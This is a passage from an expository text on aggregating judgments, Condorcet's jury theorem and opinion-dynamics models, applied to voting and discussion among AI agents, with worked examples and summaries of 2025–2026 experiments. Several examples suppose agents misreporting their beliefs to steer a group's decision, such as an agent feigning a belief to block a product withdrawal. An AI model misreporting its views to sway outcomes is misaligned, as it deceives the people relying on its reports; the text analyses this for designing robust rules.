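- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's answers, the group's answers stay the same.

Taking the median for each question breaks only collective rationality. Averaging breaks both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. If two members answer 10 and 20, the average is 15, but if the first member then switches to 15, the average rises to 17.5. Letting one member decide everything breaks anonymity. Adopting whichever complete set of answers most members submitted breaks issuewise independence.

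### Why the median resists misreporting

Dietrich and List consider issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity the easiest conditions to question. It is odd, for example, that a group's GDP estimate should ignore its members' views on productivity. But both help protect a group against dishonest answers. A rule is manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's answer to some question can move that answer towards their own view by misreporting their opinions.

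Expert 2 believes there are 39 million workers and thinks the median of 26 million is too low. Reporting 66 million would not change the median, because 26 million would still be the middle value. Reporting less than 26 million would lower it. If the group used the average instead, a false report of 66 million would raise its estimate from 30 million to 39 million, the number Expert 2 believes is right.

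By Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every consistent profile can resist manipulation only if it satisfies both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, a member can change the group's answer to one question by lying about another. Suppose the experts derive GDP by multiplying the two medians, which gives 2,756 billion. Expert 1 thinks the true figure is 2,900 billion. Expert 1 can claim 27 million workers instead of 25 million, which makes 27 million the median and raises the group's GDP figure to 2,862 billion.

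Theorem 3 follows from the first two theorems. For connected questions, no rule that resists manipulation can also satisfy universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality.

One extreme answer also cannot shift the median far, which matters even if everyone is honest. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models give legal advice, uses the median score from panels of three AI judges for this reason. If two judges give a score of 1 and the other gives 0, the median is 1 and the average is 0.67. Using the average instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on the two measures that depend most on professional judgment.

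### Ways out and what they cost

One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. As a group, D, E and F accept p and "if p then q", so the company withdraws the version, although two of the three agents are against it. Premise voting can even overrule a unanimous group. Suppose a version is safe only if its import, calculation and saving modules all work, and D, E and F each think a different module is faulty. Every module passes by two votes to one, so the group declares the version safe, although all its members consider it unsafe.

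The result also depends on which statements count as premises. If the company first votes to reject q and then votes to accept p, it must reject "if p then q" to stay consistent. The group has to override the majority on whichever statement comes last, so the order of the votes matters, as it does in a majority cycle. Even when the premises are clear, the group may be able to break them down further. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe a group in which majorities reject A and B separately but accept "A or B". The statement "A or B" therefore passes if the group votes on it directly and fails if the group votes on A and B separately.

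Premise voting gives even well-meaning agents a reason to misreport their beliefs. E is convinced that withdrawing the version would be a mistake. If E pretends to believe that the fault cannot corrupt files, p loses its majority and the group no longer has grounds for withdrawal. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) reports that if all members care most about the conclusion and vote on the premises accordingly, premise voting gives the same result as a direct vote on the conclusion. This holds for conclusions that require either every premise or at least one premise to be true.

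A direct vote on the conclusion avoids these problems. The group answers only one question, so it cannot contradict itself, and with two options no agent gains by misreporting. But the group gives no reasons for its decision. If the agents in the module example vote that the version is unsafe, the engineers still don't know which module to repair.

The group could also choose the consistent set of answers closest to its members' answers, measured, for example, by the number of disagreements. For D, E and F this produces a three-way tie, since each agent's set has four disagreements with the other two. Suppose instead that seven agents vote, three answering like D, two like E and two like F. D's answers are now the closest, with eight disagreements, compared with ten for E's or F's. The group therefore withdraws the version, which overrules the four-to-three majority against q but keeps the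 two five-to-two majorities. This method doesn't require anyone to say which statements are premises, but it breaks issuewise independence, so agents can manipulate it.

Voting on each question separately gives consistent results if the agents' opinions fit certain patterns. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002), List proved that majorities are consistent if the agents can be lined up so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of agents, the majority then always agrees with the agent in the middle. D, E and F cannot form such a line, because each is alone on one of the three statements and would have to stand at one of the two ends. When the answers are numbers, it is enough that, of any two members, one gives answers at least as high as the other's on every question.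 Expert 1 breaks this pattern by giving the highest productivity and the lowest number of workers. A designer cannot guarantee that opinions will fit either pattern.

A group can also require larger majorities. When contradictions involve three statements, a group is guaranteed to be consistent if it accepts only statements that more than two thirds of its members support. But D, E and F would then accept none of their three statements and none of the negations.

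Finally, agents could report probabilities. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) shows that weighted averages of probabilities can stay coherent on connected questions without making anyone a dictator. If D, E and F are certain of their answers, their averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for "if p then q" and 1/3 for q, and these figures are compatible. The contradiction returns if the company treats every probability above one half as a yes.

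### Which vote finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz compared premise and conclusion voting on questions with a right answer. In their model, the conclusion is true only if two premises are both true. Voters judge each premise independently and are equally likely to be right about either. The table applies their formulas to three voters when each premise has an even chance of being true. A group is "right for the right reasons" under premise voting if the majority vote on each premise is right, and under conclusion voting if most members are individually right about both premises.

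| Voter's accuracy on each premise | Procedure | Right conclusion | Right for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | premise voting | 71.0% | 42.0% |
| 60% | conclusion voting | 73.4% | 29.5% |
| 80% | premise voting | 90.1% | 80.3% |
| 80% | conclusion voting | 89.1% | 70.5% |

Premise voting is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. Conclusion voting can do better when only the conclusion has to be right, because a voter's mistakes sometimes cancel out. If P is false and Q is true, a voter who gets both wrong still correctly rejects "P and Q". This helps conclusion voting most when groups are small, voters are unreliable and the conclusion is usually false.

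Conclusion voting can fail badly in larger groups. List considers a person who is right about each of two premises 65% of the time. When both premises are true, that person accepts the conclusion only about 42% of the time (0.65²). With 101 such voters judging independently, a majority accepts the true conclusion only about 6% of the time, while premise voting accepts it more than 99% of the time. More premises make the problem worse. With ten, a voter must be right about each premise more than 93% of the time to have a better-than-even chance of accepting a true conclusion.

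Voting directly on the conclusion works better when the conclusion is easier to judge than the premises. List's example is a panel that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. Each expert will probably notice if something is wrong but is unlikely to identify the faulty part. The experts then scatter their votes against different parts, as in the module example, and a large panel that votes part by part will almost certainly approve a dangerous shuttle. The choice of method also depends on which kind of error is worse. When every premise must hold, conclusion voting accepts fewer false conclusions but rejects more true ones, so it is the more cautious way to decide whether something is safe.

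### Agents that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Most votes among AI agents are conclusion votes. Self-consistency, for example, counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that different sound arguments can lead to the same correct answer, so ignoring the reasoning need not matter if the wrong answers are scattered. That is plausible for a numerical problem with many possible wrong answers, but not for a yes-or-no question, which has only one.

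*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses conclusion voting to decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Five AI judges each give an overall verdict, and a patient counts as eligible if at least three say so and all five give a clear answer. Trials usually have several entry criteria. If two judges accept a patient and the other three each reject the patient over a different criterion, the verdict is "ineligible", even though on each disputed criterion four of the five judges think the patient meets it.

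By contrast, the three AI judges in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) vote separately on each assertion in an answer. If an answer contains three assertions and each judge rejects a different one, every assertion passes by two votes to one. The answer then gets full marks, even though each judge alone would have given it two thirds.

In some systems, agents vote for one another's complete answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a simple voting method that works this way. The winning answer includes the reasons of the agent that wrote it, and these are consistent if that agent reasoned consistently. But the agents that voted for it may have agreed only with its conclusion.

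No published experiment seems to have compared premise voting with conclusion voting among language-model agents, so it is unclear how often the two methods reach different decisions or which is more accurate. In theory, premise voting is the better choice when agents judge the separate steps well but make mistakes in combining them, or when they tend to ignore the criteria they are supposed to apply. In both cases, agents must state their actual reasons, and the votes don't show whether they do.

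Discussing reasons could remove some contradictions. If E shows F a corrupted file, F has to accept p and, since it already accepts "if p then q", should accept q as well. The majorities then agree on withdrawal. Discussion could also reveal that E and F oppose withdrawal for incompatible reasons, since F denies the risk that E accepts. But if they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, the company still has to choose a voting procedure.

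Agents may also lose track of relevant facts as they talk. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had groups of agents discuss moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. The test left out cases that the single model got wrong and a group might have corrected, so the result doesn't show that groups do worse overall.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) examined the link between reasons and conclusions more directly, in 1,980 discussions within groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. It used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how far people who share reasons also share preferences. The agents matched human groups on the quality of the discussion process, but their index scores rose only slightly, and mostly on tractable rather than ethically contested questions. The index does not measure whether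 majority judgments are logically consistent, but the small gains are a reason to doubt that discussion alone will bring agents' reasons and conclusions into line.

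## Why a majority can be more accurate than its members

When agents judge a factual question separately, their majority can be right more often than any one of them. Condorcet's jury theorem sets out the conditions for this, and it is the main theoretical reason to ask several agents the same question and count their votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. An odd number of agents, N, vote, and the group adopts the majority's answer. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

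- Competence: every agent has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: given the true answer, one agent's vote carries no information about another's.

The probability that the majority is right then rises as N grows, and it approaches 1.

Three agents are enough to show how this works. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

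p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If three agents are each right independently with probability p = 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The gain over a single agent is 3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. For example, if each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

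Adding two agents to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing votes differ by one. Two correct votes can then overturn a wrong majority, and two wrong votes can overturn a correct one. If each agent is right with probability p, the first outcome is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, or 1.5 times as likely when p = 0.6. At p = 0.6, the majority's accuracy rises to about 0.753 with eleven agents and 0.979 with 101. At p = 0.4, it falls to about 0.247 with eleven. Agents who are barely better than chance need a very large group to become accurate. At p = 0.51, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only 73.7% of the time.

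### What the two assumptions require

Agents have to be competent whichever answer is true. Suppose nine in ten versions of a program are safe, and every agent calls every version safe. Each agent is right 90% of the time, and so is the majority. Adding more agents doesn't help, because they are all wrong about every dangerous version.

Votes are not necessarily independent just because the voters don't influence one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Two agents that never communicate may read the same misleading error log, and if one of them is wrong, the other probably is too.

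*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows how much accuracy a majority vote can lose when its members share errors. The paper describes three classifiers that label the speakers in recordings of city council meetings, all using the same model but with different kinds of input. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time.

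### More than two options

With three or more options, a vote can find the correct answer even if each agent is usually wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's jury theorem to plurality voting. If agents vote independently and with the same probabilities, and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, then the correct answer is more likely than any other to win. Its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows.

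A group's vote can be more accurate than its members because, in a large group, each answer's share of the votes is close to the probability that an agent chooses it. Suppose each agent chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. In a large group, the correct answer gets about 40% of the votes and the runner-up about 30%. Plurality voting picks the correct answer 51.2% of the time with 11 agents, 87.3% with 101 and 98.0% with 301.

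The correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer matters more than whether agents are right half the time, so it helps if the wrong answers are scattered. If 51 agents are each right 51% of the time and there is only one wrong answer, the vote is right 55.7% of the time. With two wrong answers, chosen 25% and 24% of the time, it is right 97.2% of the time. But when the lead is small, the group must be very large. If each agent chooses the correct answer 34% of the time and each of two wrong answers 33% of the time, even 1,001 agents find the correct answer only 48.9% of the time. Eleven agents find it 26.8% of the time, less often than one agent alone, because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure.

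List and Goodin also compared plurality with rules that use full rankings, which they generated from the same probabilities. With 51 voters and probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, plurality was right 66.6% of the time, pairwise majority voting 74.0% and the Borda count 76.0%. They conclude that the rules differ little in accuracy. This fits their other examples with 51 voters, where the best rule beat plurality by less than four percentage points. But the gap of nine points in this example would matter to most designers.

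### How many agents are enough

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, derived a minimum accuracy for a vote among language-model agents that answer independently and with the same probabilities. Their Theorem 1 is

P(y_mv = 1) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y_mv is the answer that wins the vote, and answer 1 is the correct one, so the left-hand side is the probability that the vote is right.
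- N is the number of agents.
- K is the number of possible answers.
- Δ is the margin, the probability that an agent gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most popular wrong answer.
- exp is the exponential function.

With four options and a margin of 0.1, K/Δ² is 4/0.01, so the theorem applies only to groups of more than 400 agents. This condition comes from the method of proof. The vote is certain to be right if the actual vote shares differ from their expected values by less than Δ in total. The proof limits this total with an inequality that allows √(K/N) for ordinary random variation, so the inequality helps only when √(K/N) is smaller than Δ, that is, when N exceeds K/Δ².

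Smaller groups can still do well. List and Goodin give an example with four options, whose probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the margin is 0.1. Their exact figures show how cautious the bound is. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simpler bound, 1 − (K − 1)exp(−NΔ²/2), which is much closer to the exact figures in this example.

| Agents | Exact accuracy (List and Goodin) | Minimum from *Odds Law* | Minimum from Choi and colleagues |
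|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 87.3% | none | none |
| 301 | 98.0% | 33.4% | none |
| 601 | 99.8% | 85.1% | 5.0% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 98.0% | 28.7% |

For small groups, Choi and colleagues offer Theorem 1.A, which holds for any number of agents N if each agent's probability p of being right is more than ½. The probability of a correct majority is then at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents that are each right 80% of the time, this lower bound is 59.3%, while the exact probability is 94.2%. Neither theorem covers five agents facing a hard multiple-choice question on which the correct answer is their most likely choice but they choose it no more than half the time. In groups that small, the exact probabilities are easy to add up instead.

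### Giving better agents more weight

Giving every agent an equal vote can make a group less accurate than its best member. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so asking the strong agent alone would be more accurate.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how best to combine the votes of people who share a goal but differ in ability. If the votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being correct, and adopts the answer with the greater total weight.

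*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives these weights from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds on a hypothesis. An agent with competence p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote "yes" when "yes" is true as when "no" is true. Each independent vote therefore multiplies the odds on its answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote. If one answer is more likely from the start, the designer adds the logarithm of its initial odds to its total.

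In the example, the strong agent's vote multiplies the odds by 9. Each weaker agent's vote multiplies them by 7/3, so two multiply them by about 5.4. If the two weaker agents both disagree with the strong one, it rightly outvotes them, with a natural-log weight of 2.20 against their combined 1.69. If a third weaker agent joins and all three disagree with the strong one, they outvote it, because their votes together multiply the odds by 12.7. This group of four is right 91.0% of the time, slightly more often than the strong agent alone.

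Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, describe a group of five voters in which two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If all votes count equally, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, while one of the best voters alone is right 90% of the time. Giving the better voters more weight raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%. The two best voters then decide the outcome when they agree. When they disagree, the majority of the other three decides it, and is right 64.8% of the time.

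A small change in competence can change which voting rule is best. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, the voters' competences are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the most competent voter should decide alone. If the least competent voter improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule. An agent that is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose.

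Agreement between agents is stronger evidence when there are more options. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses the weight log(pm/(1 − p)), which assumes that each agent's errors are spread evenly over the m wrong options. With three wrong options, the strong agent in the first example has a weight of 3.30 and the weaker ones 1.95 each. Two weaker agents that agree now outvote the strong one, because they would rarely choose the same wrong answer by chance.

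The designer has to know how competent each agent is, but Berend and Sapir note in *The range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that this information is often far from complete. A company can estimate competence from questions with known answers, but an agent that does well on those may do worse on the questions the company needs to settle.

### Many samples from one model

If all the agents are equally competent, their votes get equal weight and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this result to justify self-consistency, which takes a vote over repeated answers from a single model. Self-consistency is the most direct practical use of the jury theorem in AI.

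Self-consistency meets the independence condition unusually well, at least for one question at a time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that repeated answers are independent draws if the question, instructions, model and settings stay the same. The competence condition is more likely to fail, because a model that is usually right may still be wrong more often than right on a particular question. More samples then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

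Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions. On three quarters of them, each sample is right 80% of the time, and on the rest only 20% of the time, so its average accuracy is 65%. A majority vote over eleven samples is then right 74.4% of the time, whereas the theorem would give 85.1% if applied to the average accuracy. No number of samples can raise the vote's accuracy above 75%, because adding samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer to each question, and that answer is wrong for a quarter of the questions.

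Across the whole set of questions, these samples are not independent. A wrong answer is evidence that the question is hard, so the other samples are probably wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the assumptions of independence and competence. Independence is plausible when each question is treated separately, but then it becomes clear that competence fails on some of them. Averaging over all the questions hides those failures but makes the votes dependent.

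A weaker version of the theorem allows for this. It requires competence to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but accuracy approaches a limit that can be below 1 as the group grows. The limit is the share of questions on which agents are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

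### What a divided vote reveals

Sasahara and colleagues also calculated how often a user would see competent agents disagree. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two agents are on each side, so a lone dissenter is not enough. For four or more independent agents, with q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

1 − q^(N−1)(Np + q) − p^(N−1)(Nq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one agent is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 agents and a competence of 0.9, the first is negligible and the second is about 39%. The panel therefore splits visibly about 61% of the time, even though its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

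As the group grows, a visible split approaches certainty faster than a correct majority if competence is below 0.8, and more slowly if it is above. In a large group, each extra agent multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq), where p is competence and q = 1 − p. The two factors are equal when p² = 4pq, which means p = 4q, or p = 0.8. At or above that level, a correct majority is more likely than a split in a group of any size. Below it, a split eventually becomes more likely, first with 6 agents at a competence of 0.6 and with 14 at 0.7.

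The boundary is no reason to stop adding agents, because a split vote can still be right. With 14 agents at a competence of 0.7, the vote is both split and right about 89% of the time. Designers can use the boundary to work out when users who see the separate votes should expect disagreement. They can't use the existence of a split to identify questions the model is weak on. In the self-consistency example, samples split about four to one on both easy and hard questions, with the majority right on the easy ones and wrong on the hard ones.

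If agents are known to be competent, the margin of a vote indicates how likely the majority is to be right. With 14 agents at a competence of 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Opposing votes from equally competent agents cancel out in pairs, so a vote of eight to six is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of two to nil.

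Because opposing votes cancel out, agents that all want the right decision can have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Suppose nine agents with a competence of 0.7 vote on whether a new version is safe, and safe and unsafe versions are equally common. The company wants to release it only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. Under majority rule, one agent's vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. Those eight votes cancel out, so an agent that thinks the version is safe can rely only on its own judgment, which is right 70% of the time. It should therefore vote against release. If every agent reasons this way, the group rejects a version that all nine consider safe.

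The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in juries and notes that adjusting the voting rule can make honest voting rational again. Here, the company could require six votes out of nine for release. An agent's vote then changes the outcome only when the other eight split five to three in favour. If the agent also thinks the version is safe, the split becomes six to three and the chance that the version is safe rises to 92.7%, so the agent can vote for release.

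## Discussion as repeated averaging of opinions

In the examples so far, discussion changed the agents' opinions, and then a vote or a judge made the decision. If the agents instead revise their opinions by a fixed rule until they agree, the discussion is itself an aggregation rule, because each profile of initial opinions leads to exactly one group opinion. In the best-known model of this kind, agents repeatedly average the opinions they hear.

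### The DeGroot model

The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the model in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as a probability. Each agent also gives a fixed weight to every opinion it hears, including its own, and its weights add up to one. In every round, agent i replaces its opinion with the weighted average

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t),

where x_j(t) is agent j's opinion after t rounds and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j.

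Suppose two agents, G and H, estimate the probability that the fault in the accounting program can corrupt saved files. G starts at 0.9 and H at 0.3. G gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and H's a weight of 0.2. H gives G's opinion a weight of 0.4 and its own a weight of 0.6.

| Round | G | H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
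| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |

The gap shrinks to 0.4 times its size in every round, so the agents converge. We can find the value they converge to from a weighted average of their opinions that stays the same from round to round. Let G's share of that average be π and H's share 1 − π. After one round, G's old opinion makes up 0.8 of G's new opinion and 0.4 of H's, so its share of the average becomes 0.8π + 0.4(1 − π). This equals π only if π is 2/3. The average is therefore 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7 in every round. Since the gap shrinks to zero, both agents end at 0.7, compared with 0.6 for an equal average of their first opinions.

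*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general result that the consensus is an average of the agents' first opinions, weighted by each agent's influence. An agent's influence is the sum of the weights that all agents give its opinion, each multiplied by the influence of the agent that gives it. The result holds if every agent can affect every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Without the second condition, two agents could keep swapping opinions and never agree.

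### Whether the agents count equally

Several theorems in earlier sections require a rule to treat all members alike, which the DeGroot model usually doesn't do. G's first opinion counts twice as much as H's because G gives its own opinion more weight than H gives its own. If the company delays the release whenever the probability of corrupted files exceeds 0.65, this difference determines whether the release is delayed, although nobody chose to give G more influence.

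Influence is equal only if the weights each agent receives also add up to one. Here G receives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and H only 0.8. When influence is equal, the group's average opinion never changes during the discussion. (The martingale model of debate assumes something similar about agents' expected opinions.)

Agents told to weigh every opinion equally can still have unequal influence. Suppose four agents exchange opinions with a coordinator but not with one another, and all five give equal weight to their own opinion and each one they receive. The coordinator then has 38% of the influence and each of the others has 15%.

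Unequal influence can improve accuracy, as in weighted voting, but only if the more competent agents have more influence. In the DeGroot model, agents have more influence if they trust themselves or occupy a central position, and these may not be the more competent agents.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

When the opinions are probabilities, the DeGroot consensus is their weighted average, called a linear pool. The main alternative, a logarithmic pool, averages their logarithms and rescales so that the probabilities of all the options add to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. With influences of 2/3 and 1/3, the logarithmic pool of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the linear pool.

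Logarithmic pooling gives more weight to opinions near certainty. If H put the probability at 0, the logarithmic pool would be 0 unless G put it at 1. With G's opinion unchanged, the linear pool would be 0.60.

Logarithmic pooling handles evidence that all the agents share better than linear pooling does. Suppose G and H, now with equal influence, see a test result that is four times as likely if the fault corrupts files as if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool is the same whether they update on the result before or after pooling. The linear pool is 0.80 if they update before pooling and 0.86 if they update after.

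Linear pooling sets the group's probability for each option using only the agents' probabilities for that option, a property called issuewise independence. Suppose one agent gives three possible causes of a fault probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal weights, a linear pool leaves the first cause at 50%, while a logarithmic pool raises it to 56% because the agents disagree about the other two.

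Neither pool adds up independent evidence. If two agents start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that makes corruption 80% likely, both pools give a combined probability of 80%, while Bayes' rule gives 94%.

### Attachment to first opinions

People often keep disagreeing after a long discussion, which the DeGroot model rules out for a connected group. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, allows for this by mixing each agent's first opinion back into every round:

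x_i(t+1) = s_i × (weighted average of the opinions agent i hears) + (1 − s_i) × x_i(0).

The number s_i, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility to influence. If it is 1 for every agent, the model reduces to DeGroot's.

If G and H both have a susceptibility of 0.8, they settle at about 0.76 and 0.58. They haven't agreed, so the group needs a further step, such as averaging the final opinions, which gives 0.67. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that, under this kind of update, the group's average remains a weighted sum of the first opinions, with weights that add up to one. In this example the weights are about 62% for G and 38% for H.

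A single agent attached to its first opinion can determine the outcome. If G has a susceptibility of 0.8 and H a susceptibility of 1, both end at G's first opinion of 0.9. The same happens however slight G's attachment is, because G adds its first opinion back into its average in every round, while the influence of H's first opinion shrinks to nothing.

### Why averaging stays within the first opinions

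A weighted average with no negative weights can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. So every opinion stays within the range of the initial opinions, no matter how many rounds of averaging there are. This is also true in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which only adds the initial opinions back into each average.

Agents sometimes have good reason to move outside the range of their first estimates. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), groups of four agents estimated how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. Each agent knew one private fact. For some roles, all the facts pushed the number in the same direction, so the correct answer lay beyond every first estimate. When agents shared explanations as well as numbers, the agents in 220 of 240 groups ended close to both the correct answer and one another, compared with 8 of 240 groups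 when they shared only numbers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, so even recent models seldom worked out the missing facts from the numbers alone.

### Where groups of language models end up

Yazici and colleagues tested the DeGroot model on groups of 20 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work for 80 rounds. In the instructions, the researchers gave each agent a starting position (for, neutral or against) and a weight for its own opinion. Another language model scored every message.

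The agents came close to agreement, with final opinions that had an average standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the DeGroot model didn't reliably predict which opinion they would settle on. It correctly classified final opinions as for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. In 150 runs that began with a large majority on one side, groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism leaned towards approval.

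The model did predict how fast the agents would converge. In the example of G and H, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per round. For a larger group, the corresponding factor is |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the table of weights with the second-largest absolute value. Disagreement should then halve about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, and the measured times matched this closely. In these experiments, the network of who hears whom helped determine how soon the agents agreed, but was of little use for predicting what they would agree on.

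In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), Probine, Bayiz and colleagues looked for what the classical models leave out. They simulated groups of 30 agents, running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. They added a term to the Friedkin–Johnsen model that pulls every agent towards one fixed opinion, b, which can differ by language model and topic. They fitted each version to some discussions and tested it on others.

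Adding b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. It helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, all except Gemma 3 on climate change. Attachment to first opinions made almost no difference. In the fitted equations, the first opinions together receive at most 12% of the weight in the long run, and b receives the rest. This would explain why first opinions seemed to have no lasting effect on the groups in the Gemini experiment.

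Some of this movement may have little to do with discussion, since a version of the equations in which agents ignore one another predicted the outcome best for several combinations. The fitted b can also reflect the instructions and flaws in the scoring of messages, so it doesn't directly measure what a model favours.

A group's opinions can drift even when its agents are designed to average them. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model put the belief into words, a second call to the same model turned the words back into a number, and a formula updated the listeners' beliefs. In a test with 20 agents and an invented policy question, stubborn agents' final beliefs were close to the Friedkin–Johnsen model's predictions (R² between 0.93 and 0.99,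 where 1 is a perfect fit).

When the agents were easily persuaded, small misreadings accumulated. Groups that started at an average of 0.50 ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The update rule favoured neither side, so the shift must have come from translating beliefs into words and back.

### Why other experiments found a close fit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the classical models. Five agents with different starting positions discussed an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The researchers scored the messages and estimated the weights that best reproduced each round from the one before. The DeGroot model's sum of squared errors was 0.009 with DeepSeek V3, 0.11 with Qwen2.5 and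 1.10 with Mistral Large. The errors for the Friedkin–Johnsen model followed the same order. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches how groups of language models behave, across several model families and tasks.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Yazici et al., who used the first opinions and the assigned weights to predict where a discussion would end. He et al. estimated the weights from the discussion itself and checked how well the model reproduced single steps. A model can reproduce single steps well but still predict the final opinions badly. If a group's average drifts by 0.01 per round, each step still looks like averaging, but after 20 rounds the average has moved by 0.2.

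The fit also had many free parameters for the amount of data. Five agents have 20 weights to estimate, or 25 parameters with susceptibilities, and a 20-round discussion gives fewer than a hundred data points. He and colleagues did not test their estimates on a new discussion. The invented topic may also have improved the fit by giving the models less of an opinion to return to, although Akbar and colleagues found strong drift on an invented topic too.

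### Opinions that leave the initial range

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) tested whether agents stay within the range of their first opinions. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, each giving probabilities for its five most likely answers. In each of five further rounds, every agent read its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models.

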